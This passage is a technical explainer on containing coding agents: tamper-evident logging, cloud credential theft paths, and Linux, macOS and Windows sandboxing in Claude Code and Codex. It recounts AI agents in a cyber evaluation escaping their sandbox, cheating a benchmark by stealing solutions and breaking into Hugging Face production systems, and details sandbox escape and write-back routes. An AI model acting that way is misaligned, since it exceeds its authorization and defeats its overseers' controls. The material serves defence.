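Beshane's receipts are meant to ensure that evidence of a decision survives a crash. A program checks a request against a policy, writes a record of its decision, and returns a signed receipt with a flag showing whether the record had reached the disk. With four worker threads, the prototype handled about 27,000 requests a second when it didn't wait for the disk and about 240 when it did.

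A client that keeps its receipt can later challenge the operator to produce the matching record, which helps if somebody deletes the record. But Beshane assumes that the keys, the running program and the policy are sound. The prototype doesn't authenticate the user identity, model identity or timestamp that a caller supplies, and it doesn't cover requests that bypass the checker. An agent with a shell can therefore supply false details in a request or run a script that never contacts the checker.

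*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes Sello, a design in which the outside service that receives an agent's call signs a receipt for it. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it to a public append-only log. Figuera assumes an adversary who controls the agent and the infrastructure that runs it, but not the services' signing keys. Such an adversary can delete every local log but cannot forge a receipt from an honest service.

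A receipt of this kind proves only what the service could observe. A code-hosting service can attest that it received a push, but not that tests passed on a laptop or that the developer approved. If the agent reads her cloud profile from disk and calls no service, there is no receipt. The receipts also identify the caller by a hash of its access token, so if the agent uses the developer's own token, its calls look the same as hers.

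Figuera lists other limits. A service can collude with whoever runs the agent. The log can prove that it contains a receipt, but not that it returned every matching one. If a service's key leaks, verifiers reject receipts logged at or after the revocation time, but forgeries logged earlier still pass. Verifiers use the log's clock because a thief can write any time into the receipt itself. The most immediate obstacle is that services have to choose to issue receipts, and Figuera put adoption in 2026 at zero.

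### Forward-secure logs

After an incident, the developer will want a log that the agent could not rewrite. Schneier and Kelsey proposed a way to protect log entries written before an attacker takes over the machine in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). They give the steps in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*.

The logging machine and a trusted machine start with the same secret key, A₀. For entry j, the logging machine computes a running hash, Yⱼ, from the encrypted entry, its type and the previous running hash. It then computes an authentication code from Yⱼ and the current key, Aⱼ, and stores the code with the entry. It hashes the current key to get the next one, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and erases Aⱼ.

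The hash is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. An attacker who takes over after entry 500 finds A₅₀₁ but cannot recover A₅₀₀ from it, so they cannot produce valid codes for altered versions of the earlier entries. They can still delete entries, but the trusted machine will detect the gap when it next receives the log. That machine has A₀ and can check every entry by deriving each key in turn. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) points out that this makes it slow to check a late entry in a long log.

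The scheme does not protect entries written after the takeover. Schneier and Kelsey say that the machine will then write whatever the attacker wants. If the harness keeps the log under the developer's account, the takeover may begin at the agent's first tool call, because code that the agent starts may be able to read the current key from then on. The scheme would then protect entries from earlier sessions but not from the one under investigation.

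Logging in the kernel can keep the signing key out of an attacker's reach until they gain root. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues built such a system, Nitro, for *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025). They assume that an attacker cannot read secrets in kernel memory before becoming root, and that the machine periodically sends its logs to a trusted machine. Nitro signs each event immediately, because an attacker who gains root could otherwise alter events still waiting for a signature. It also encrypts the stored authentication codes, because an attacker who could read them could delete the latest entries and restore an older code that matched what remained. In the researchers' tests, Nitro lost almost no entries under heavy load, while other systems lost 31 to 98 per cent.

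### Copies in an append-only store

Cryptography can reveal that log entries are missing but cannot prevent their deletion. Schneier and Kelsey noted that preventing deletion requires media that nobody can overwrite, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. They considered their cryptographic scheme interesting only where the logging machine lacked a constant, reliable connection to a trusted machine, because with one it could send each entry there as soon as it wrote it.

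A developer's laptop is usually online while a hosted agent works, so sending log entries to a remote store is practical. The store should let the laptop add entries but not change or delete existing ones. If the credential on the laptop also permits deletion, the agent can use it to delete the remote copy, so the store's administrator credentials have to stay off the laptop.

Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for an organisation's internal audits. For disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral party, they periodically publish a hash of the log to a public blockchain. In their tests, this cost $2.30 per 100,000 events at one hash per 100 events. An attacker who takes over the host can still rewrite anything logged since the last published hash, unless a copy is already stored elsewhere.

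They also state that their recorder protects the events it receives but does not guarantee that it receives every event. If the harness is its only source, the remote log will accurately record the command that ran the tests but not that the test code opened the cloud profile. Recording that access requires a log of system calls, which the kernel can provide.

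## How code on one machine gains access to a cloud account

A program can find cloud credentials in places other than the developer's cloud profile. Her company might also run the coding agent overnight on machines rented from the cloud provider, to work through a list of issues. Nobody has logged in on those machines, and there may be no profile file to steal, but a script that the agent starts there can often still call the cloud provider.

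The provider's command-line tools and programming libraries check a fixed sequence of places for credentials and use the first they find. A hostile script can load the same libraries.

| Where the credential is | Who can read it | How long it lasts | Does it work from another machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile file in a home directory | Programs running under that account, and root | Access keys: until somebody revokes them. Saved login tokens: usually hours | Yes, unless a policy restricts where requests may come from |
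| Environment variable | The program, those it starts, and usually others under the same account | Depends on the credential stored there | Same as for a profile file |
| Instance metadata service | Any program on the machine that can reach the service's address | About six hours on AWS, with automatic renewal | Same as for a profile file |
| Workload token, a file that the cluster places in a container | Programs in the container that may read the file, and root on the machine beneath | Often between an hour and a day, with automatic renewal | Usually, if that machine can reach a service that accepts the token |

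A long-term access key is the most useful of these to an attacker. Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious AI skills, compromised npm packages, and 100+ intentionally vulnerable AWS environments* describes a leak in which the repository containing the keys was taken down quickly, but the keys stayed valid for another 48 hours. Temporary credentials shorten that period only once the attacker has lost access to the machine, because until then a script can collect each new set.

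### From a notebook server to a database

*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026), a report for the security company Sysdig, describes an intrusion on 10 May 2026. The attacker used a known flaw to enter an internet-facing server running marimo, a program for writing and running Python notebooks. Thirty seconds after connecting, the attacker was searching `.env` files, the environment variables of running programs and the AWS profile. The attacker found two cloud credentials.

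About an hour later, the attacker used one of them from other addresses to call AWS Secrets Manager, a service that stores passwords and keys and returns them to any identity with permission. The service returned an SSH private key that worked on a bastion, a server staff use to reach an internal network. A file on the bastion contained a database password. The attacker then copied the full contents of an internal database. The work on the bastion took less than two minutes.

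Clark says the whole chain took under an hour, but the report's timestamps span about 69 minutes. Clark also concludes that a language model composed the commands as it went, partly because they requested a database table that nothing on the bastion had mentioned. That inference is plausible, but a person could have used the same credentials. The attack worked because a credential on the notebook server gave read access to the SSH key for another server.

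The attacker sent 12 requests for secrets from 11 network addresses in 22 seconds. A policy that limited the credential to the company's own addresses would have blocked these requests, but the attacker could still have sent them from the notebook server.

### The instance metadata service

The instance metadata service exists so that nobody has to store an access key on a cloud machine's disk. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), it works as follows:

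1. An administrator attaches an IAM role to the machine.
2. A program on the machine sends a web request to 169.254.169.254, a local address that AWS's own infrastructure answers.
3. The service returns the name of the role and, on a further request, a temporary set of keys for it with an expiry time.
4. The program signs its calls to AWS with those keys and asks for new ones before they expire.

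The service grants a machine's role to any program on that machine that requests it, whatever user account the program runs under. It identifies the machine that sent the request and requires no password. Running the agent under its own user account would therefore protect the developer's files, but the agent could still obtain the machine's role unless a further rule blocked it.

In the original version, a single plain web request was enough to read the keys. Some applications fetch addresses supplied by strangers, for instance to preview a link. A stranger could give such an application the metadata address, and it would fetch the keys and display them. Security engineers call this attack server-side request forgery, and it makes the application a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

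The second version, IMDSv2, adds a session token. A program must first obtain the token with a PUT request instead of a GET request, then include it in a header of each later request. An attacker who controls only the URL that an application fetches cannot change the request type or add a header. The service also does not issue a token if the request contains a header that many proxies add when forwarding traffic.

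The hop limit also restricts how far the reply containing the session token can travel. Every network packet carries a counter that each router reduces by one, and a router discards the packet when the counter reaches zero. AWS lets the administrator set the counter's starting value for this reply. With a value of 1, the reply reaches the machine but is discarded if the machine tries to forward it. This protects a machine misconfigured as an open proxy or router.

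Neither measure restricts code already running on the machine. The agent's script can send a PUT request and add the header, and the reply reaches it without crossing a router. IMDSv2 protects against an outsider who tricks a program into fetching an address, but not against a program that can write its own requests, such as a coding agent with a shell.

### How a container obtains the role of the machine beneath it

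A container usually has its own network address, but the machine forwards its traffic, so the metadata service receives the request from the machine and returns credentials for the machine's role. With IMDSv2 and a hop limit of 1, the session token doesn't reach a container on a separate virtual network. It does reach a container that shares the machine's network, and administrators often raise the limit to 2 because some containers rely on the service. The hop limit doesn't help if administrators also leave IMDSv1 enabled, because a container can then request credentials without a session token.

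Many companies run their containers on Kubernetes, which manages a group of machines called a cluster. Each machine is called a node, and it runs containers in small groups called pods. The node has an IAM role with the permissions it needs, such as permission to download container images. A pod may need different permissions, such as permission to read one storage bucket.

Workload roles give pods their own cloud identities. Each pod runs under a service account, which is an identity inside the cluster. The cluster signs a token that names the service account and puts the token in a file in the pod. The pod sends the token to the cloud provider, which checks the signature and returns temporary credentials for the role an administrator has assigned to that service account. Two pods on the same node can therefore have different cloud permissions.

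Code in a pod that has its own workload role can also use the node's role, unless an administrator blocks pods from reaching the metadata service. On Amazon's managed Kubernetes, the node's cloud credentials also identify the node to the cluster, so someone who steals them can try them against both the cloud account and the cluster.

The theft is hard to spot. Microsoft points out in an article about Azure's equivalent service that containers running AI models have legitimate reasons to request credentials from it, so a compromised container's request looks routine.

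### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of whether AI agents can find and exploit software flaws. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face believes they were trying to cheat by stealing the benchmark's solutions, according to its summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

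Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were involved. The disclosure described one autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, gave a detailed timeline. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes many agents in separate test runs. The agents used two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that did most of the damage, and they exchanged credentials and techniques on an improvised message board.

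OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. The agents also ran without OpenAI's production system prompts and automated reviewers. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production coding harness and system prompt could reduce the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than one per cent of the baseline. If that result holds up, an agent in ordinary use is much less likely to carry out such an attack. A stolen credential would still permit whatever Hugging Face's settings allowed.

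The main steps follow, with times in UTC. Most come from OpenAI's report, but the steps at 19:53 and 22:43 come from Hugging Face's timeline, as reported in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Time | Identity the agents were using | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Test sandbox with access to a package server | A route to the internet |
| 10 July, 09:41 | Member of the public | 14 Hugging Face user tokens, from a public dataset |
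| 11 July, 04:38 | Hugging Face user | A production worker's environment variables |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Hugging Face user | The ability to run commands on a worker |
| 11 July, 17:58 | Production worker | Cloud credentials from several workers |
| 11 July, 19:53 | Storage driver | Root on a node |
| 11 July, 20:18 | Identity that could read the cluster's secrets | A key to the company's VPN |
| 11 July, 22:43 | Connector shared between clusters | Cluster administrator rights |
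| 12 July, 09:50 | Identities named in forged tokens | Files in internal storage |

#### The package proxy

OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet. They installed software through Artifactory, a package server on OpenAI's network that fetched packages for them. Many workloads used the same Artifactory credential. In May, agents discovered they could make Artifactory fetch from other addresses too, so Artifactory was another confused deputy.

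On 26 June, agents exploited a flaw to turn the shared credential into an administrator's token. Their activity eventually made Artifactory unavailable. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July and rebuilt it without the shared credential. It resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the agents regained internet access just after midnight.

On 9 July, one agent gained root in the virtual machine that contained its sandbox and tried to reach the internet from there. OpenAI's rules for direct connections blocked the attempt, but the agent then got out through Artifactory. OpenAI had not separated what a sandbox could do through Artifactory from what Artifactory itself could reach.

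The agents also took over a code-testing application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, and used it as an outside base. noze, citing Hugging Face's timeline, puts the first commands run there as root at 04:01 on 9 July, but OpenAI puts the first code execution at 08:30 and the first confirmed root access at 11:34.

#### The worker's environment

Hugging Face's dataset workers open the files that users upload, partly to show previews. The agents used user tokens they had found to upload a dataset that caused a worker to return its environment variables without running any of the agents' code. Within half an hour, live production credentials were on the message board for other agents to use.

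The environment included a fixed password for an internal database, according to a summary of the timeline by the security company Anzenna. The process that parsed strangers' files also held production secrets, so a flaw in the parser was enough to expose them. The same flaw would have been far less useful to an attacker if the parser had run without those secrets.

Eleven and a half hours later, a second flaw let the agents run commands on a worker. The first flaw only disclosed files, according to the later timeline reported in trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026). This corrected Hugging Face's first disclosure, which had described both flaws as ways to run code.

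#### The node's credentials

Before they could run code, the agents tried to make a worker send a request to the metadata service. Anzenna reports that a list of permitted addresses blocked the attempt. Once their own script was running on the worker, it could call the metadata service directly, and the list no longer applied. Each time the script started on a new worker, it sent back temporary credentials for the node's role. By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 workers.

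Here the pod was not separated from the node. According to noze, Hugging Face blocked pods from the metadata service across the cluster only after the incident.

The node's role had fairly narrow permissions, which limited the damage. Anzenna reports that AWS denied every call that would have changed something in the cloud account. One GPT-5.6 agent tried the node's credentials against the cluster. It could read information about that node and its pod, but the cluster refused its requests for wider listings and for secrets.

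#### The cluster

Another agent got further by using the node's identity to request service account tokens for the cluster's storage driver. A node may request these tokens because it has to supply them to the pods it runs. The cluster issued them with a lifetime of 24 hours. As trackr.live points out, the agent obtained them through a documented interface rather than by stealing them.

The storage driver had permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster, and no policy rejected pods with dangerous settings. The agent created a pod that could read and write the node's whole filesystem, which gave it root on the node. It then spread to eleven nodes, with copies that restarted if somebody deleted them. OpenAI confirms that the agent gained root on at least one production node, but says the agent entered an existing privileged workload.

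At this stage, nothing prevented a compromised node from taking on the storage driver's identity, and the driver's permissions covered far more than storage.

#### The shared secret store

Kubernetes keeps passwords and keys in objects called Secrets. Datadog Security Labs warns that permission to list Secrets is enough to read them all. One production Secret held 136 keys, including a key for joining the company's VPN and the credential for a connector, an internal service that gave access to several clusters. Encrypting the stored data doesn't prevent this kind of theft, because the cluster decrypts a Secret for any identity with permission to read it.

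Hugging Face had issued the connector's credential once, shared it between clusters and placed it in a group with unrestricted administrator rights. According to the timeline, the agent became administrator of two clusters within one second, at 22:43. OpenAI puts this at around midnight and says the agent gained administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and a privileged pod in another. Both accounts agree that the agent used the credential to get from one cluster into others.

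In the timeline, the agents first gained administrator rights about six and a half hours after the first command on a worker. OpenAI's figure of under 13 hours is for a later point, when the agents had administrative and host-level access across several clusters.

The cluster's secrets also included the private key that signed Hugging Face's identity tokens. With it, the agents could forge a token for any identity, and they used one to download a private 731 MB file belonging to CyberGym, another cybersecurity benchmark. Hugging Face later replaced the key, but trackr.live notes that replacing a key doesn't immediately stop old tokens from working. A service that has saved a copy of the old public key accepts forged tokens until it refreshes that copy or the tokens expire.

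Hugging Face also restricted access to its source code by network location, so the agents used the VPN key to enroll their outside base in its VPN and then downloaded four private repositories. Limiting access to machines on the internal network gives little protection if the key for joining that network is in the same store as the other secrets.

#### What the agents reached

Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets, all apparently containing benchmark solutions. It found no tampering with public models or datasets. The agents also obtained write access to some of Hugging Face's source code, but accounts of what they did with it are harder to reconcile. noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes. OpenAI says the agents modified a private repository, opened a draft change and triggered an automated build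 that sent a signal out over the network. It also says that nobody merged the change and that it never reached production. Hugging Face's finding may describe what remained after the cleanup.

Hugging Face's interactive replay of the timeline shows 17,613 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents took 4,914 of these in the first two days, before they had broken into the company's systems, so the total does not measure how many attacks its controls faced. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* adds evidence from outside the two companies. It describes 544 objects that a threat-monitoring service catalogued from two public repositories where the agents had stored tools and stolen files. The objects were uploaded between 17:01 on 11 July and 01:38 the next morning, which matches when both companies say the escalation happened.

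Hugging Face's monitoring connected the suspicious signals but rated the result too low to wake anyone. OpenAI had an earlier chance to intervene on 27 June, when an alert led its staff to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call team advised that the run didn't need to stop.

#### OpenAI's own cloud environment

On 13 July, the agents also stole the key that Artifactory used to sign its access tokens. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found signing-key material and code for forging tokens that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's cache, and used them to make themselves administrators. OpenAI treats this as separate from the chain that led to Hugging Face, but it followed the same pattern.

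That afternoon, agents took cloud credentials from a compromised worker and read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud secrets manager, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. About an hour later, one of them used a publicly known kernel flaw to escape an Artifactory container and become root on the node. The agents then gained administrator rights over the cluster and created load balancers in OpenAI's cloud account that may have exposed part of its internal systems to the internet. They had Artifactory's signing key, so they could keep their access to it without leaving a program running.

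## Separate user accounts and restricted processes

Hugging Face's dataset worker parsed strangers' files under an identity that also held production secrets. The developer's laptop has the same weakness while the agent runs as user 1000. The simplest fix is a separate account, so she creates user 1002 and starts the harness as that user. When one of the agent's scripts tries to open her `.env` file, the kernel denies access, as it did for the web server running as user 1001.

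### A dedicated account for the agent

The new account has its own home directory. The developer's cloud profile, SSH key and release-signing key stay in her home directory, and if only the owner has permission to read them, the kernel won't let user 1002 open them. Scripts the agent starts can't stop her programs, attach to them or read their environment variables. They also can't use her `ssh-agent`, because its socket accepts connections only from her account. Logs that record user IDs now show which actions were the agent's and which were hers.

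Several common settings undo this separation:

| Setting | What the agent regains | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A group that both accounts belong to | Every file that the group may read or write | Give the agent a group of its own |
| `sudo` without a password | Root, and through it every account | Leave the agent out of the `sudo` rules |
| Access to the container daemon | Root, in effect | Leave the agent out of the daemon's group |
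| Files that everybody may read | Any secret stored in them | Close the developer's home directory to other accounts |
| A working directory that both accounts can write to | A way to change files that the developer later runs | Give the agent its own copy of the project |

Docker's daemon normally runs as root and starts containers for any program allowed to connect to its socket. A script with that access can use it to start a container that mounts the host's whole disk, and then read or change any file there.

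World-readable files are even more common. Many systems let every account read new files by default and rely on the home directory's permissions to keep other users out. Cloud tools usually restrict their own credential files, but an `.env` file the developer made in a text editor may be readable by every account.

The agent needs the project's code. If it works in its own clone, the developer can fetch its commits and read them before running anything. Fetching transfers the project's files, but not the hooks and settings in the clone's `.git` directory. The clone can have its own `.env` file with the password to a throwaway database.

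A separate account does not restrict the agent's network access. The agent can still upload what it can read, connect to a database on the laptop that requires no password, or request role credentials from the metadata service on a cloud machine.

### Privilege separation

Some tasks need a right that the agent's account lacks, such as pushing a commit with the developer's SSH key. Copying the key into the agent's home directory would undo the separation between the two accounts. Niels Provos, Markus Friedl and Peter Honeyman described a better solution in 2003, which OpenSSH's remote login server uses.

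The server needs root to use the machine's private key and to start a session as whichever user logs in. It also has to parse data from strangers who have not yet logged in. OpenSSH divides these jobs between processes:

1. A small privileged process, the monitor, starts an unprivileged child for each connection. The child runs under its own account and can see only an empty directory.
2. The child exchanges messages with the stranger and does the complicated parsing.
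3. When the child needs a privileged operation, such as checking a password, it sends the monitor one of a few fixed requests over a private channel.
4. The monitor checks that the request is valid at that stage of the login, performs it and returns only the result.
5. After a successful login, a new process continues the session under the user's own account.

An attacker who exploits a flaw in the parser therefore controls an account with almost no rights. The attacker can still send requests to the monitor, but the monitor is small enough to audit closely, which was Anderson's third requirement.

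For a coding agent, the large unprivileged part would be the harness and everything it starts. The privileged part would be a small program under another account that can, for instance, push a given commit to a given branch. This program has to accept only a narrow set of requests, because if it ran arbitrary commands, the agent would regain the developer's access.

In many coding agents, the harness instead runs under the developer's account and restricts only the commands it starts, so the trusted part is large and processes text written by strangers. Pirch and colleagues found both approaches among the assistants they examined. IronClaw confines the tools it calls directly, but not those it reaches through MCP servers, which are separate programs that give an agent extra tools. NemoClaw puts the whole agent in a sandbox.

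#### Codex's accounts on Windows

OpenAI's Codex uses dedicated accounts on Windows. In the first version, commands ran under the developer's account with a restricted token, a Windows object that makes the system perform a second check before each write. This worked well for limiting file writes. But to limit network access, Codex could only set environment variables that sent traffic to a dead address, and programs that opened their own connections ignored them. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Windows Firewall can match a user but not the extra identity inside a restricted token.

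OpenAI added a setup step that needs administrator rights and creates two local accounts. A firewall rule blocks outbound traffic from one of them. The harness still runs under the developer's account, but it starts a small runner program under one of the new accounts. The runner creates a restricted token for that account and uses it to start the command.

OpenAI wanted sandboxed commands to read whatever the developer could read, so the setup grants both accounts read access to her profile directory, which a separate account would normally lack. Her cloud profile normally inherits that permission. The accounts make the network block enforceable, but they don't stop the agent from reading her stored keys.

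### Landlock, seccomp, bubblewrap and Seatbelt

A process can also give up rights without changing its user ID. Linux has three common ways to do this and macOS has one. Child processes inherit all four restrictions, and a restricted process can usually add more but cannot remove any.

| Mechanism | What it restricts | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Landlock (Linux) | Reading, writing and executing files, by directory; newer versions also cover some network use | Close files that the process already has open |
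| seccomp (Linux) | Which system calls a process may make, and with which numeric arguments | Tell one file path from another |
| Namespaces, set up by bubblewrap (Linux) | Which files, processes and network connections exist from the process's point of view | Restrict what a process does with a file that the setup includes |
| Seatbelt (macOS) | File access by path, network connections and messages to other programs | Protect anything that the profile allows |

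A program can use Landlock without an administrator's involvement. It tells the kernel which kinds of access to control and which directories to exempt, and the kernel refuses those kinds of access everywhere else. The protection depends entirely on the policy. For example, the Landlock policy that Codex keeps as a fallback restricts writes but leaves the entire disk readable, according to OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation*.

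With seccomp, the kernel runs a short filter on each system call. The filter receives the call's number and arguments, but it receives a file path only as a memory address and can't read what is stored there. It can therefore block all network socket creation, but it can't allow access to the project's files while refusing access to the cloud profile. An ordinary process must set the `no_new_privs` flag before it installs a filter. After that, programs such as `sudo` don't run with their owner's privileges when the process starts them. Without this rule, an attacker could start `sudo` under a filter that made one of `sudo`'s safety checks fail.

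Bubblewrap is a small program that builds a restricted environment out of Linux namespaces, each of which gives a process its own version of some system resource. It starts with an empty filesystem and adds only the directories the caller names, either writable or read-only. If the caller leaves out the developer's home directory, a script can't open the cloud profile stored there. A separate process namespace with a fresh `/proc` hides the environment variables of the developer's other programs. An empty network namespace has no route off the machine.

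With Seatbelt, the macOS kernel checks each operation against a profile of rules. Because the rules refer to paths, a profile can forbid writing to a file that doesn't exist yet.

All four rely on the kernel, so a kernel flaw can defeat them. A sandboxed process can escape more simply by using a program outside the sandbox, such as the container daemon, because the restrictions apply only to the process and its descendants. On macOS, Anthropic warns that allowing Apple Events, which are messages that make other applications act, lets sandboxed commands launch applications outside the sandbox. Under Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), a command can launch a Windows program through a Unix socket. Claude Code blocks Unix sockets on Linux and WSL only if the user has installed an optional seccomp filter.

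### What Claude Code and Codex CLI restrict by default

The table compares Anthropic's documentation from October 2026 with OpenAI's from June and July.

| | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on? | No, the user has to turn it on | Yes |
| What it covers | Shell commands and the programs they start | Commands, the programs they start and built-in file operations |
| Where commands may write | Working directory, a temporary directory and any added directories | Workspace and temporary directories |
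| What commands may read | The whole computer, except certain directories | Almost anything the user can read |
| Network | Through a local proxy; new domains need approval | Off |
| Mechanism on Linux | Bubblewrap, with optional seccomp | Bubblewrap and seccomp |
| Mechanism on macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| On Windows without WSL | None | Restricted tokens, with separate accounts in the stronger mode |

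Except in its first row, the Claude Code column describes the sandbox after the developer has turned it on. OpenAI's *Sandbox* says that Codex applies its sandbox automatically in the default permission mode. This fits the results of the tests described earlier.

#### Reads

Both sandboxes would stop the agent's test run from changing the developer's cloud profile, but not from reading it. Anthropic says that its default still allows commands to read credential files, and Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect.

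Blocking the network limits what a script can do with a stolen key, but the script can still leak it. It can print the key, which the harness will pass to the model, or hide it in a project file that the developer later pushes. If the developer has allowed a domain such as `github.com`, the script can upload the key to somebody else's repository there. Anthropic says its proxy allows or blocks a connection based on the hostname that the client supplies and does not, by default, inspect the encrypted traffic, so code may be able to disguise its real destination.

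The default is wide because a build may need compilers, libraries, caches and settings from all over the disk, and a missing one causes a confusing failure. Wiesen rejected AppContainer, Windows' built-in application sandbox, because it suits programs whose access needs are known in advance.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists limits on network access and writes as mandatory, but only recommends blocking reads outside the workspace. That ranking is reasonable if the network is fully closed. But many developers allow access to at least a package registry and a code host, so reads of credential files should be blocked from the start.

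Both products can provide one. In Claude Code, the developer can set the sandbox to block specific credential files, or to block reads of her home directory outside the working directories. But the built-in file tools run outside the sandbox, so a sandbox rule against reading the profile doesn't stop the Read tool. A permission rule that denies Read stops both the Read tool and sandboxed commands, because Claude Code also adds such rules to the sandbox.

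Codex has permission profiles, which were still in beta in July. An example profile in OpenAI's *Permissions* denies reads of the whole disk, then makes exceptions for the workspace and a minimal set of system files. A profile can also deny access to every file whose name ends in `.env`. On Linux, Codex looks for matching files before it starts the sandbox, and a depth limit on that search can leave a deeply nested file exposed.

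#### Ways around the sandbox

Commands sometimes fail inside a sandbox, so Codex and Claude Code both let them run outside it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex asks the user before it edits files outside the workspace or runs a command that needs the network. In Claude Code, the model can request to retry a failed command outside the sandbox. The permission mode normally determines who approves the retry, but if the developer has already written a rule allowing that command, it runs outside the sandbox without a prompt.

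Claude Code also runs commands unsandboxed if the sandbox can't start, for example because bubblewrap is missing. One setting makes it exit instead, and another stops it from retrying commands outside the sandbox. Anyone who relies on the sandbox as a boundary needs both settings. Codex on macOS refuses to run a command if Seatbelt can't enforce the chosen policy.

### Files that a trusted program runs later

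A sandboxed process has to write somewhere, usually in the project. Suppose the agent fixes a failing test and adds a line to the test file that opens the cloud profile. The line fails in a sandbox that doesn't include the developer's home directory. But when the developer runs the test in her own terminal to check the fix, the line runs as user 1000 and can open the profile, even though the sandbox enforced every rule correctly.

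The write-back problem arises whenever a program with more access than the agent runs code or applies settings from a file that the agent could write. These files include build scripts, Git hooks, editor tasks and the harness's own project settings. Project settings are especially useful to an attacker because several harnesses support hooks, commands that the harness runs automatically at certain moments, such as the start of a session. These hooks commonly run outside the sandbox.

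#### Cymulate's findings

*The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, April 2026) reports this weakness in three coding agents. The researchers work for Cymulate, which sells simulated attacks for testing defences. In each case they assumed that hostile code, or a model following hostile instructions, was already active inside the sandbox.

| Program | Weakness | Vendor's response |
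|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on Linux | The sandbox protected the project's settings file only if the file already existed, so a command could create it | Anthropic released a fix 16 days after the report |
| Gemini CLI | The sandbox container could write to the user's main settings directory | Google acknowledged the report but had released no fix after 90 days |
| Codex CLI | The file-writing tool could create the project's settings directory, if it was missing, without approval | OpenAI closed the report as informational |

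The new settings took effect when the user next started the agent. Claude Code and Codex CLI had to be started in the same project, but Gemini CLI could be started in any directory because its new settings applied to all of the user's projects. The directory containing those Gemini CLI settings also held the user's Google login token, which code in the container could read immediately. On Windows, Gemini CLI looked in the project directory for the program that locates its container software, so a planted program could run before any container started.

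The Claude Code flaw arose because bubblewrap makes a path read-only by mounting something over it, which requires a file or directory to exist there already. Most projects had no settings file, so bubblewrap could not protect that path. Claude Code now creates an empty read-only placeholder there while a sandboxed command runs.

OpenAI disputed that the Codex finding was a vulnerability, saying that prompt injection was out of scope and that changes to the settings file required approval. Kalendarov and colleagues replied that prompt injection was only the means of delivery, and that Codex didn't ask for approval when the `.codex` directory didn't exist yet. OpenAI's own code supports the second point. rreichel3-oai's *Protect first-time project .codex creation across Linux and macOS sandboxes* describes the same gap and a change that closes it in the sandbox. Testing would be needed to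 confirm that the change covers every case the researchers demonstrated.

One of their two Codex attacks used a notification command, which runs outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* now says that Codex ignores this setting in a project's own settings file. It also says that Codex loads project settings only after the user has trusted the project. That does little against write-back, because a developer who has been working in a project has usually trusted it already.

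Kalendarov and colleagues conclude that built-in sandboxes may give a false sense of security. Their results support this for the versions they tested, but the errors were in which files the sandboxes left writable, and the kernel mechanisms themselves worked. Vendors can correct such errors, as Anthropic did.

#### Settings that the agent cannot change

The remedy is to put the settings under another user's control. NVIDIA says the harness should not even be able to prompt the user to approve such a change. On the developer's laptop, an administrator account can own the settings file and give the agent's account read-only access. If the agent can write to the directory, it can still delete the file and create another with the same name, so the administrator should own the directory too, or mount it read-only in the agent's environment. The files have to exist before the agent starts, even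 if they are empty.

Harnesses often keep session history beside their settings and need to write to it, so it is easier to put the policy in a separate file for the whole machine, which both Claude Code and Codex support. Claude Code uses the administrator's value for an on-or-off setting but merges lists from several files. A developer can therefore still add a readable directory or an excluded command unless the administrator has locked that list, and some lists cannot be locked.

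If the entire harness runs under the agent's account, the agent gains much less by tampering with settings. Any hook it adds runs as user 1002, the agent's own account, and so gives it no new permissions unless the sandbox had imposed tighter limits than the account does. But if the developer starts her own copy of the harness in the agent's project directory, the hook can run with her permissions.

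Build scripts and tests can't be read-only, because the agent has to edit them. Claude Code protects shell start-up files, editor settings and Git hooks in the project, but it can't protect the code that the developer asked it to change. Anthropic gives the example of a developer who lets `docker compose` run outside the sandbox. A file in the project determines what the command does, so the agent can edit that file and then run the command with the developer's full access. It is safer to run the project's code under the agent's account, even when checking the agent's work, and to read the changes before running any of them as user 1000.

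## Containers and virtual machines

A separate user account keeps the agent's scripts out of the developer's home directory, but they still run on the same system as her programs. If she runs the agent in a container or a virtual machine, she decides which files, processes and network connections are available to it.

### What a container separates and what it shares

A container is a group of ordinary processes whose view of the machine the kernel restricts. Container software such as Docker does this with the same Linux namespaces that bubblewrap uses. It fills the container's filesystem from an image, a packaged copy of the files a program needs. The developer could build an image with the project's compiler and libraries, then mount the agent's clone in the container so that this one directory of the laptop also appears inside.

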